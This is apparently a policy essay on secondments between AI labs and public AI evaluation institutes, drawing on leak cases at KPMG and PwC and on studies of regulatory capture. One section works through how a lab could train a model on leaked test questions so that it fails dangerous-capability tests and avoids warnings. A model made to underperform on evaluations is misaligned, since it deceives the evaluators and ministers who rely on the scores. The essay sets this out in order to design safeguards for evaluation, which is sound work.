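These stories are mainly about knowledge. Dan Costello, a human resources official at NASA's Johnson Space Center, thought exchanges could also build trust with companies more quickly, but he was describing what he expected, since NASA was still hoping to set up its own exchange. Not everyone became more attached to their host. James McLain said "the grass is not greener on the other side" after a year at a private healthcare company, and he came back more committed to the veterans' hospital where he worked.

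Accounts like these show what people did and what got in their way, but they are much weaker evidence of how well exchanges work in general. The Partnership for Public Service relied largely on people who had run the schemes or taken part in them, and it had no comparison group of similar officials who had not taken part. Quiroz was promoted soon after his exchange, but a manager chosen for such a scheme might have been promoted anyway. Programme managers also said that they had avoided conflicts of interest. They may be right, but they would probably not know about a conflict that someone had concealed.

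People may also misjudge how much an experience changed them. Wilson cites a review of studies on how education changes political attitudes, which found that people often describe an experience as influential even when before-and-after surveys detect no change. They may forget what they used to think, or feel that a sensible person ought to have learned something from a year abroad. In Mitchell's 2012 survey, 73% of Erasmus students said studying abroad had made them feel more European to at least some extent. In her later study, which surveyed a different group of students before and after their time abroad, the average rise was only 0.12 on a seven-point scale.

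A public institute could test evaluators before and after a posting, along with similar colleagues who stayed at the institute, instead of relying on memories. It could measure knowledge by asking how labs make particular decisions and having the labs check the answers. It could measure trust by asking how much evidence evaluators would want before accepting various claims from a company. It could look for growing agreement by giving everyone the same invented test results and asking whether a model with those results was safe enough to release.

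If the returning evaluators knew much more than before but judged the invented model as their colleagues did, the posting would have done what the institute wanted. If they had become more lenient, their managers would need to find out why. They might have learned that a worrying result was usually harmless, or just become used to seeing it.

### What people can learn only by being there

An evaluator can stay at the institute and still read a company's safety policy, ask for its test results and interview the people who ran the tests. A posting is worthwhile because it can teach the evaluator things that nobody writes down, perhaps because they seem too obvious, and that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about.

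A lab might tell an institute that its model succeeded in 4 out of 50 attempts at a hacking task, or 8%. An evaluator working in the team that ran the test might see that software crashes caused 20 of the failures. Without those attempts, the model succeeded 4 times out of 30, or 13%. The engineers may have left out the crashes without meaning to mislead the institute, because they considered them too ordinary to mention. After the evaluator returns, her institute can ask every lab how many attempts failed for technical reasons.

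She could also see how people behave when the written rules are inconvenient. A policy may require a senior manager to review every serious warning before a launch, but reading it won't tell her whether engineers hesitate to call a warning serious because the review takes a week, or whether everyone knows that one manager never delays anything. An interviewer might hear about this from an unusually frank employee. Someone who sat with the team through two launches would be more likely to notice it herself, though she would have seen only one team and might mistake its habits for the whole company's.

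Lab researchers would learn different things at an institute. One might spend her first week trying to work out which safeguards are switched on in a poorly documented model a company has just sent. At her own lab, she may have sent out models documented just as poorly and never heard about the trouble this caused. When she goes back, she can make sure the next model comes with a clear description of its settings. She could also watch what happens to a finding after the technical work ends. A careful estimate with a wide margin of error may become a single sentence in a briefing for a minister, and she would see which details officials asked about and which they ignored.

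It is harder to show that someone has to move to learn such things. Kolympiris and colleagues argue that secondment achieved what lighter contact did not, because most rotators had already reviewed for the NSF from outside, yet their own colleagues benefited only after the full-time posting. But the study selected only colleagues who had won no NSF money in the years before the posting, so it could not have detected an earlier benefit. Its finding that longer postings had more effect is better evidence that time inside matters.

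Participants in the American exchanges also thought that visitors needed time. Meghan Chu, a civilian Navy employee, found that staff at her host company had to build contacts and find their own projects, which was difficult in six months. McLain thought it was important to be there full-time, because some of his projects became very intense and a host might not rely on someone who could suddenly disappear. On a three-month posting, an evaluator could spend much of her time getting access to computer systems and working out whom to ask for help.

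## What sensitive information could leak, and in which direction?

An evaluator who returns from a lab may bring back secrets along with useful knowledge. University scientists who worked at the NSF could teach their colleagues what they had learned without obviously harming the agency, but a lab researcher who returns from a public institute might know which questions the institute will ask her employer's next model.

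Sensitive information could travel along four routes:

| Route | What could leak | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| From a lab to the state | How the lab trains a model it hasn't released | The lab, if officials use the information for something other than testing |
| From one lab to a rival, through the institute | A model's weaknesses or its launch date | The lab that trusted the institute with its model |
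| From the institute's private tests to a lab | Questions, answers and scoring rules | Everyone who relies on the results |
| From classified work to a company | What the intelligence services know about a threat | The government and its sources |

The institute sends an evaluator to the lab to learn, so some information has to reach the government. The lab will worry more about that information spreading to other parts of the government, which may be negotiating to buy the lab's models or investigating the company.

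Leaks between rival companies are a risk mainly when the institute is the host. It holds confidential findings about several companies, and a visitor from one of them may work near the people who test the others. She could learn something valuable by accident, such as a competitor's two-month launch delay.

Labs may see some private test questions even without an exchange. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an online connection to the developer. The questions then pass through computers the company controls, although a contract can forbid it from keeping them. A secondee might also know the answers to those questions, and the tests the institute hasn't run yet.

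Classified information should be the hardest to obtain, since most visitors from labs would lack the clearance. But a cleared researcher could reveal some of it without quoting a document. If she returned to her lab and trained its model to refuse questions about one obscure chemical, outsiders might notice the refusals and guess what the government was worried about.

### Documents and know-how

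An institute can't control know-how the way it can control a document, by keeping it on its own computers, recording who opens it and taking it back at the end of a posting. Suppose a lab has spent eight months and £20 million on a training method that never worked. An evaluator who heard about it on a posting and later joined a rival could save his new employer from the same mistake by remarking in a meeting that the idea wasn't worth trying. He wouldn't have copied anything, and he might not even remember where he had heard it.

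People can also leak short pieces of information from memory, such as a launch date or a pass mark, whereas nobody can memorise a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Locks and passwords therefore protect the weights much better than they protect an institute's plans. An American audit firm once obtained its inspector's plans partly from copied files and partly from a phone call.

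### How KPMG got its inspector's plans

KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audits other companies' accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of its American audits each year. The PCAOB keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm, so that auditors can't improve their files in advance. KPMG admitted what happened between 2015 and 2017 as part of a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (*In the Matter of KPMG LLP*, 2019).

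In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. On his last day at the PCAOB, Sweet transferred confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them.

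Over lunch on his first day, Sweet's new colleagues at KPMG asked him about the inspections. He later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within about a week, Sweet had handed over the list of banking clients. By then KPMG had locked the files for all but two of the audits due for inspection, and it apparently changed none of them. But Sweet told some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which helped them prepare their answers.

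He also shared the selection criteria with a consultant whom KPMG had hired to predict the next year's inspections. He gave a colleague the PCAOB's confidential inspection comments on a rival firm's audit of a Spanish bank, because KPMG was trying to win a different Spanish bank as a client.

Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's, had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG in August 2015, while her friend Jeffrey Wada stayed at the PCAOB. In March 2016, soon after learning he had missed a promotion, Wada called Holder and gave her the 2016 list, reading out the names of 13 KPMG clients that the PCAOB planned to inspect. This time KPMG could still change the files, because auditing standards allowed 45 days after an audit report to finish assembling them. Staff went back over the files of seven banks. A partner hid the reason by telling colleagues that the work was a routine part of a programme covering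 35 banking clients.

The inspectors then had no criticism of KPMG's audits of the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where it had often done poorly. They singled out two of the audits as especially good. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work in six of them.

In February 2017, Wada gave Holder a list of 47 more clients. Sweet warned some of the partners responsible for them, and one partner suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information. That partner's concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

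The PCAOB relied on secrecy, but it had not stopped Sweet from copying files to his own drive. Wada could get the KPMG lists even though his job at the time was to inspect another firm. The PCAOB also had a rule against inspecting a firm while seeking a job there, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that Holder broke, in *5 Former KPMG Executives And PCAOB Employees Charged In Manhattan Federal Court* (2018). No computer system could have stopped Wada from reading 13 names over the phone. The scheme ended because he and his friends needed help from people who weren't part of it.

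KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicit use of PCAOB data and for cheating by its staff on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined the firm's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

The criminal convictions did not last. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019, and a judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both remained free on bail while they appealed. In 2023 prosecutors conceded in a *Motion Information Statement* to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit that they had not shown that the inspection plans were "property", as the fraud law required. The plans had value only for regulation. The appeals court sent the cases back for dismissal, according to the law firm King & Spalding's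 Auditor Liability Bulletin. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that Holder, Sweet and two KPMG partners also had their convictions thrown out.

### What 50 leaked questions could do

The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* quotes an SEC official who described the KPMG scheme as "literally stealing the exam". A lab that stole an institute's test questions could train its model on them.

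An institute might have 200 private questions about carrying out cyberattacks, of which a model can solve 80, or 40%. If 50 of the questions leak and they are typical of the whole set, the model could solve 20 of them before the leak, along with 60 of the other 150.

If the lab trains the model to pass every leaked question, its score becomes:

(50 + 60) ÷ 200 = 55%

If the lab trains it to fail every leaked question, its score becomes:

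(0 + 60) ÷ 200 = 30%

If the institute's cyberattack test questions leaked to a lab, training on them could change a model's score without changing how good it is at cyberattacks, which would mislead the evaluator. A lab might want a high score on a test of safeguards and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If the institute warned ministers about every model that scored above 35% on its cyberattack test, a lab could avoid a warning by training its model to fail. The lab might also distort a score by accident, if someone saved the questions in a folder that engineers later used as training material.

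The institute could check for a leak by writing new questions of the same difficulty. The model would score about 40% on them, compared with 55% on the old set. With only 50 new questions, that 15-point gap could conceivably be luck, but with 200, luck would be an unlikely explanation. A model trained to fail would show a gap of only 10 points, which is harder to detect. The PCAOB's ten replacement inspections were the same kind of check.

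New questions would help less against leaked know-how. A returning researcher might remember none of the 200 questions but know that a third of them involve stealing passwords. Her lab could train its model to do badly on that whole topic, and the model would fail the new password questions as well as the old ones.

### The PwC partner who advised on tax law

Sweet and Holder had changed employers, whereas Peter Collins kept his job leading the international tax practice at the accounting firm PwC Australia while he advised the Australian Treasury on laws to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. That made him more like a secondee, although he only attended consultations. *PwC* (2023), by the Australian Senate's Finance and Public Administration References Committee, describes the case.

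Collins signed confidentiality agreements with the Treasury in December 2013, April 2016 and February 2018. He nevertheless passed the government's plans to colleagues in Australia and overseas, and PwC used them to help clients avoid a law that took effect in January 2016. According to the committee, this put A$180 million of tax at risk each year. The first round of the work earned PwC at least A$2.5 million. A fine based on the firm's known fees would have been far smaller than the possible loss to the public.

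At least 63 people at PwC received an email containing confidential information about the new law. PwC pointed out that one message had gone to two large mailing lists and had not looked like a breach of confidence, so many recipients may have done nothing wrong. But by then the Treasury could no longer keep its plans within the group it had consulted.

The main safeguard was Collins's signature. PwC had no adequate system for managing the conflict between advising the government on a tax law and advising companies on how to deal with it. According to the committee, PwC also failed in its legal duty to report the breach to its regulator.

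Other kinds of secrecy then delayed the discovery. In April 2016 the tax office noticed companies trying to get round the new law, and later that year it asked the big accounting firms for documents. PwC held many back by claiming they were confidential legal advice. At the end of 2017 the tax office found hints of the leak in the documents it had received. Secrecy rules allowed it to express only general concerns to the Treasury, and Collins signed his third agreement a few weeks later.

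The police began looking at selected documents in March 2018. After about a year, they and the tax office decided there was too little evidence for a formal investigation. The case reached the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents, in July 2020. The Board published its sanctions in December 2022, more than six years after the tax office first noticed the avoidance schemes. It ended Collins's registration as a tax agent and barred him from reapplying for two years.

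PwC's acting chief executive apologised in May 2023 for betraying the government's trust. According to the Tax Practitioners Board, the firm has since introduced central approval and a register for confidential government consultations. The regulator closed its last cases against the firm and its staff only in October 2025 (Ravlic, 2025).

### Which controls would help?

Narrow access would have made things harder for Wada. An institute can give each visitor only the files her project requires and record who opens them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had limited access of this kind for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of a risk report by Anthropic. It drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR could check particular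 claims this way, but it might have missed problems it didn't know to ask about. A secondee with wider access would notice more of these problems, so every restriction makes the posting less useful.

The host should also supply and control the visitor's computer. The host can then block personal drives, record large transfers and keep the machine in the building, all of which would have hindered Sweet. Visitors would need a rule about chatbots too, because a visitor who pasted a private test question into her home lab's chatbot would be sending it to her employer.

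Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can examine sensitive systems more securely on site than remotely, but are also more likely to come across secrets by chance when on site. They suggest supervising visitors and keeping them physically apart from unrelated work. Their proposal is for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a lab, but the same precautions would suit a secondee.

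A confidentiality agreement gives the host something to enforce, and the Tax Practitioners Board relied on Collins's agreements when it sanctioned him. But an agreement does little to prevent a leak that nobody is looking for. Both the secondee and the home employer should sign, and the employer should promise to report any breach and accept a penalty based on the harm done as well as its own profit. A contract might be especially useful to an American institute, since a court could decide that its private tests, like the PCAOB's plans, are not property under the fraud law. A lab's trade secrets would have stronger protection, because the law has long treated confidential business information as property.

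The agreement also needs an exception to confidentiality for serious risks. An evaluator who discovers that a lab is hiding one should know in advance whom he may tell. Otherwise, like the tax office, he could have good reason to worry but not be allowed to explain why.

Separate teams can reduce the temptation to use what a secondee knows. Her lab could keep her away from the people who prepare its models for the institute's tests, but the institute would find it hard to check that she never advised them informally. A small institute could also find it hard to keep her separate while it hosted her, because it might have only one testing team.

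The most reliable way to protect a test from a departing visitor is to replace it. If an expert needs half a day to write and check each question, a new set of 200 takes 100 working days. If the visitor saw only 50, replacing those takes 25 days, so limiting access also saves money. But the institute could no longer compare new models with old ones on exactly the same questions.

A delay before joining a rival best protects secrets that soon go out of date. An evaluator who leaves government six months after a posting at Anthropic may know nothing useful about its product launches, but he may still remember a valuable training method. A delay doesn't help when a lab researcher has seen competitors' secrets at the institute, because she goes straight back to her own lab.

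Congress recently exempted company staff on an exchange with the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, from rules that could limit their contact with their old government office for one or two years after the posting. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that this will attract better candidates, and gives the example of an engineer who brings "invaluable insights and relationships" back to her company. General insights need not include secrets, but an engineer who stays in close touch with her old government office has more chances to hear some.

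### What could a lab researcher do under the American rule?

One safeguard would be to deny visitors access to commercial secrets. The Information Technology Exchange Program, which had arranged no postings by late 2006, had such a rule for company staff. Section 3704 of title 5 of the U.S. Code barred them from access to trade secrets or any other "nonpublic information which is of commercial value to the private sector organization" that employed them.

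That programme has lapsed, but Congress has since used nearly the same rule in its laws on Defense Department exchanges (reproduced by FindLaw) and the intelligence agencies' exchange (reproduced by CustomsMobile). Congress would probably want a similar rule if it let a public institute borrow researchers from labs.

Section 3704 contains no definition of commercial value and no exception for cases where a competitor agrees to share its secrets. For a lab researcher at an institute, the likely effects would be:

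| Task | Could she do it? |
|---|---|
| Test a competitor's unreleased model | No |
| Write or run the institute's private tests | Probably not, because her lab could train its models on the questions |
| Read unpublished findings about her own lab's model | Probably not, unless the lab already has them |
| Study classified threats | Perhaps, if she has clearance and the information has no value to her lab's business |
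| Improve testing software that the institute publishes | Yes |
| Run published tests on models that anyone can download | Yes |

Suppose an evaluator spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week testing unreleased models, 10 writing private tests, 5 discussing unpublished findings and 10 working on software and methods that the institute will publish. A visitor from a lab could probably do only the last of these, a quarter of the job.

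The institute could design a full-time project around what remains, such as a new way to test safeguards on openly available models. She could also explain how labs usually prepare for outside tests, as far as her employer allowed. The work would be useful, but it would teach her less about how the institute reaches its judgements, and she could do much of it from the lab.

If a looser rule let her test her own lab's models because she already knows their secrets, she would see the institute's private questions and have to judge her employer's work. According to the Partnership for Public Service, the US Office of Government Ethics has warned that company staff on such exchanges may have "divided loyalties" because their employer still pays them.

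The American rule would have kept Collins out of the Treasury's consultations, because the government's unpublished tax plans were valuable to PwC. It would also have deprived the Treasury of the advice it wanted.

The rule doesn't apply to an official posted to a company, who could see its trade secrets if the company chose to show them. An institute's evaluator could therefore do far more at a lab than a lab researcher could do at the institute. What the evaluator remembered would be mainly a problem for the lab, at least until he took a job with one of its competitors.

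### Secrets already move between labs

Labs already lose know-how when their staff change jobs. A researcher can leave OpenAI for Anthropic and take everything she remembers about OpenAI's methods. Both companies are based in California, which generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. She must still keep trade secrets confidential, but nobody monitors her first months at Anthropic on OpenAI's behalf. A secondee would face more controls and could lose her job at her home employer if she broke them.

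Supporters of an exchange can therefore argue that it would add little to a risk that labs already accept. If 100 researchers a year moved between labs and ten went on postings to an institute, most of the people carrying secrets would still be those who had simply changed jobs. The KPMG case partly supports this argument, because a ban on secondments would not have stopped either leak. Sweet took his files with him when he changed jobs, and Wada still worked for the PCAOB when he passed on the lists.

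The argument is weaker for information that a researcher couldn't pick up by moving between labs. Someone who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic knows one company's secrets and has probably never seen an institute's private tests. A visitor to an institute might see those tests, along with findings about several companies. A lab can do little when a rival hires its staff, but it may be able to stop sending models for testing if it thinks an institute has leaked its secrets.

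## Does exchange weaken oversight?

An exchange could weaken a public institute even if nobody leaked a secret. Evaluators might go easier on a lab because they hope to work there, because they have come to think as its staff do, or because they can't check what it tells them. Each of these could lead to regulatory capture, in which public oversight comes to favour the industry it oversees. Most of the evidence on capture comes from studies of the revolving door, in which people move between the overseeing body and the industry, usually by changing employer.

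### Three routes to capture

An official may do a company a favour because she hopes it will hire her, even if nobody has offered her a deal. An evaluator who wants to work at a lab might call its borderline result "a limited concern" when he would have called the same result "serious" at a company he didn't want to join.

Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, models this hope as a financial option, because the official can take the job if it becomes valuable enough and otherwise stay where she is. The option pays:

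max(0, αV − K)

Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion and a government evaluator expects to receive 0.001% of it, or $1 million, if he joins. He would give up $600,000 in government pay by leaving, so the move is worth $400,000 to him. If the lab's value rises by 10%, the move is worth $500,000, which is a quarter more. He therefore benefits from the lab's success before he owns any of its shares, provided that he will get a fixed percentage of the company. If the lab instead offers new staff a fixed dollar amount of shares, he gains nothing from a rise in the share price before he joins.

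Officials can also adopt an industry's outlook without wanting anything from it. Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies, but seldom with those who sue companies on behalf of investors. The online publication ProMarket suggests they may pick up the defence lawyers' hostility to investors' lawsuits. An evaluator who spends nine months among a lab's engineers and never meets the people who would have to repair the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack might similarly adopt the lab's outlook.

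The third danger is that officials depend on the industry for information. An honest official may reach a company's preferred conclusion because the company supplied all the facts. AI has three features that, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues, make capture more likely: the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the industry does.

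A secondment with a guaranteed return changes each of these risks, and the effect depends on whether lab staff are going to the evaluator or evaluator staff to the lab. The table compares secondments with ordinary job changes in the same direction.

| Risk | Lab researcher lent to an institute | Evaluator lent to a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Favours in hope of a job | Stronger, because she already has a job at the lab | Unclear, because he makes useful contacts but the institute knows where he has been |
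| Adopting the industry's outlook | Unclear, because she stays only briefly but has little reason to change her views | Stronger, because he brings the lab's outlook back to the institute |
| Dependence for information | Stronger, because the lab can stop lending people | Weaker, because the institute gains knowledge of its own |

A researcher who resigns from a lab to join a government institute may still have friends at the lab, but it no longer decides her pay, as it would if she were on secondment. For an evaluator who goes to a lab, the main difference between secondment and resignation is that a secondee returns to the institute, where he may spend years judging labs' models with opinions he formed at the lab.

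One advantage of secondments is that the institute knows about them in advance. People usually hide a job search from their employer, and favours to a future employer may be most common just before they leave. Charles-Cadogan cites research by Katic and Kim in which companies got better regulatory outcomes mainly before an official joined them. With a secondment, the institute can take an evaluator off a lab's models on the day he applies for a posting there.

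### Could the revolving door make officials tougher?

Companies may want former officials for their skill, in which case ambitious officials have a reason to do difficult work where people can see it. An evaluator who finds a way around safeguards that three other teams thought were secure gives labs a stronger reason to hire her than an agreeable colleague who approved the same model with little scrutiny.

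An institute without lab experience may also be easier to mislead. Suppose a company says it would need two months to prepare a version of its model without safeguards for testing. An evaluator who has worked at a lab might know that the job takes an afternoon. Colleagues without that experience might accept the delay, test the ordinary version, and learn less about what the model can do.

The chance of a better-paid job later can also help governments recruit. The head of the British government's legal department has defended the revolving door for this reason (Incerti 2025, *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*).

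### Tougher lawyers at the SEC

The best evidence for this optimistic view is *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), which followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC, 37 had left for other employers, and 103 had joined private law firms, where they might defend companies against the SEC.

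The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. The 103 lawyers won higher damages than their colleagues in the cases that involved damages, and did about as well on the other measures. If they had gone easy on companies to please future employers, their cases should have had milder results.

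SEC lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been particularly tough while at the agency, presumably because these firms wanted people who knew how to win. Damages were 28% higher in the cases of lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work than in the cases of those who joined a firm at the median. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely.

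Some results also suggested favours. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, a few outcomes were weaker for those who worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, and for those whose new firms already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts may have mattered more than courtroom skill in those jobs.

In a smaller dataset, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and the agency's other lawyers. This is reassuring about hiring former lab staff, but less so about borrowing current staff, because the lawyers had left their old firms.

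The study covers only cases in which the SEC had already decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to help a company might have argued against bringing a case at all, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but didn't charge. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could track every effect of the revolving door. Five years later, Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

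### Kinder patent examiners

Researchers can see much more of what happens at the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications. After two years an examiner might earn $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree could start at up to $160,000 in private practice.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who handled them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not easily choose the strongest applications from a favourite firm. The economists could also compare each examiner's decisions across firms.

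Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications.

Perhaps the examiners simply admired those firms' work, and for the same reason wanted to join them. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested other explanations of this kind in several ways:

- Examiners were also kinder to firms they might have joined. They granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postcode area as their eventual employer.
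- The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Three times as many examiners left for private firms in 2005 as in 2009, during the recession.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than they cited others. Supervisors had to approve every decision by a junior examiner but were too busy to check most of them properly.

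Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone made a corrupt bargain. An examiner might have been reluctant to annoy people he would soon ask for a job, and might hardly have noticed that he was being generous.

### Bank regulators and Japanese officials

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for an American bank regulator. It shows that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi reasoned that fewer would leave at those times if banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency.

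Lucca and colleagues suggest that officials learn complicated rules and then sell what they know, so they might prefer complexity to leniency. An evaluator could similarly design a test so intricate that labs had to hire her to help them through it. But the economists acknowledge that their evidence is rough. They compared how many officials left across states and years, without checking whether particular officials had been lenient with particular banks. Banks in trouble may also hire anyone who understands the regulator, whether or not that person did them a favour.

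Incerti studied what companies in Japan gain from hiring former officials, using data on the first job every former civil servant took after leaving government over about a decade. Companies that hired senior officials from the most powerful economic ministries later received more government loans, and investors reacted well to the appointments. About half of former officials went to public corporations or nonprofits, and nonprofits with former officials on their boards won more valuable government contracts.

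These officials were mostly generalists, and Incerti's interviewees often saw them as lacking technical or managerial skills, so employers probably valued them in large part for their contacts. Helping them find jobs also benefited the ministries, because a promise of work after retirement made it easier to recruit talented people at modest pay, and former officials in outside jobs extended a ministry's influence. An institute could similarly come to treat lab postings as a reward for loyal staff and become reluctant to upset the companies that provide them.

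### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they could observe different things. Charles-Cadogan describes a study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues that used payroll records for 22 million federal employees. American law restricts what officials above a certain salary can do after they leave, and suspiciously many officials earned just under that threshold. In agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with well-paid industries, about 49% of regulators appeared to be holding down their pay to protect their future options, giving up 7.4% of what they could have earned. Regulators who went through the revolving door also started fewer enforcement actions.

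This finding and the SEC study could both be right, despite the apparent contradiction. An official might start fewer cases and fight harder in those she does start, and deHaan and colleagues could measure only how hard officials fought.

The effect also depends on how visible the work is. A large court award is public, and law firms can see who won it. Outside the patent office, only the firm that benefits is likely to notice a slightly generous decision on one application among a million. Officials may therefore be toughest in work that earns them a reputation and most lenient in decisions where favors are hard to detect.

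AI evaluation includes both breaking through a lab's safeguards and deciding whether mixed results deserve a warning. Breaking through safeguards is a visible achievement that the lab may admire, while the decision about a warning is a judgement call based on results few people will see. An institute should therefore worry more about how evaluators with lab connections describe their findings than about whether they try hard enough to break a model.

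Seniority may matter too. Charles-Cadogan cites a study by Colonnello and colleagues, which found that European banks had lower capital and grew faster where former finance executives sat on their supervisor's board. In contrast, SEC trial lawyers who came from private firms made no obvious difference. Someone who sets policy affects every company, so a lab secondee is probably safer on a technical team than in a job that shapes the institute's standards.

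**None of these studies covers secondments.** Incerti points out that existing research covers one-way moves, while the theory that people absorb an industry's outlook is mainly about those who move more than once or who started in industry. The evidence is therefore weakest on the most important risk for a returning evaluator, which is that they have absorbed the lab's outlook.

### Accountants at the Treasury

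The closest British precedent for a lab lending someone to an institute is the Treasury's use of staff lent by the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. These staff advised on the technical details of tax law while their colleagues advised companies on how to pay less tax. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines how the government raises and spends money, questioned all four firms in January 2013.

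The committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, focused on a KPMG employee who had helped the Treasury design the patent box, a lower tax rate on income from patents. He then returned to KPMG and joined a team that worked on the patent box for clients. According to Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support*, Hodge called him a poacher turned gamekeeper who had become a poacher again.

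When the committee published its report that April, Hodge called the conflict of interest ridiculous and said a code of conduct should ban it (UK Parliament, *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance*, 2013). In its formal recommendation, the committee only asked the Treasury to set out, in a code for tax advisers, how firms should manage such conflicts.

The firms replied that their staff gave technical advice and did not write laws or decide policy. KPMG's head of tax, Jane McCormick, said the firm was helping clients use the patent box as Parliament intended, and that it was bringing business to Britain. Deloitte's Bill Dodwell said its secondees had all reported to experienced officials, according to Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’*. A senior official at HMRC, the tax authority, said the number of secondees was very small. Taxation's *Treasury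 figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015) later reported that the four firms had lent the Treasury eight people between 2012 and 2014.

That there were only eight is a weak defence if one of them was, as Hodge said, the lead policy adviser on a new tax break. But Hodge showed only that he had an opportunity to help KPMG's clients, not that his advice made the law worse.

The committee had a stronger point about expertise. The firms had about 250 specialists in transfer pricing (the prices that parts of a multinational company charge each other, which affect where it pays tax), while HMRC had 65. The Treasury's Office of Tax Simplification had fewer than six full-time staff, and Deloitte had lent it someone for free. A body that small may find it hard to refuse free help or to notice when the help is one-sided, and a small AI institute would be in much the same position.

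The UK Government rejected the idea of putting conflicts of interest into a code but agreed that safeguards were necessary. It said that secondees, their employers and the Treasury already signed an agreement. Secondees promised to protect confidential information and report any conflict at once, and could face disciplinary or legal action if they broke these promises. Similar promises had little effect on Peter Collins, the PwC partner in Australia who passed on the government's tax plans. The British agreement also did not stop the KPMG secondee from returning to the firm and working on the same law for clients, which Hodge objected to.

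A rule limiting what returning staff can work on could fill that gap. For example, it could bar a lab researcher from helping her lab prepare for the institute's tests for a year after she returns.

Public criticism can also discourage firms from lending staff. The KPMG secondee, Jonathan Bridges, had expected to return to his old job without much fuss, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*. PwC's head of tax told the committee that he would lend a senior person to the Office of Tax Simplification as long as nobody accused the firm of having someone on the inside. An institute that wants labs to lend good people should publish the rules beforehand, so that secondees can show they followed them.

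### What researchers know about capture in AI

Research on regulatory capture in AI policy has focused more on information and outlook than on jobs. In 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts about how AI companies might capture regulation. Such interviews show what experts worry about, but not how often capture happens.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of what AI would do made some kinds of regulation seem natural and others unreasonable. An institute could absorb industry assumptions in the same way if most of the experts its staff meet work for labs.

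Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. Businesses should have supplied more technical material than others if they were overwhelming officials with it. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not gain control of information through public comments alone. Companies may have more influence in private, where a secondee would work.

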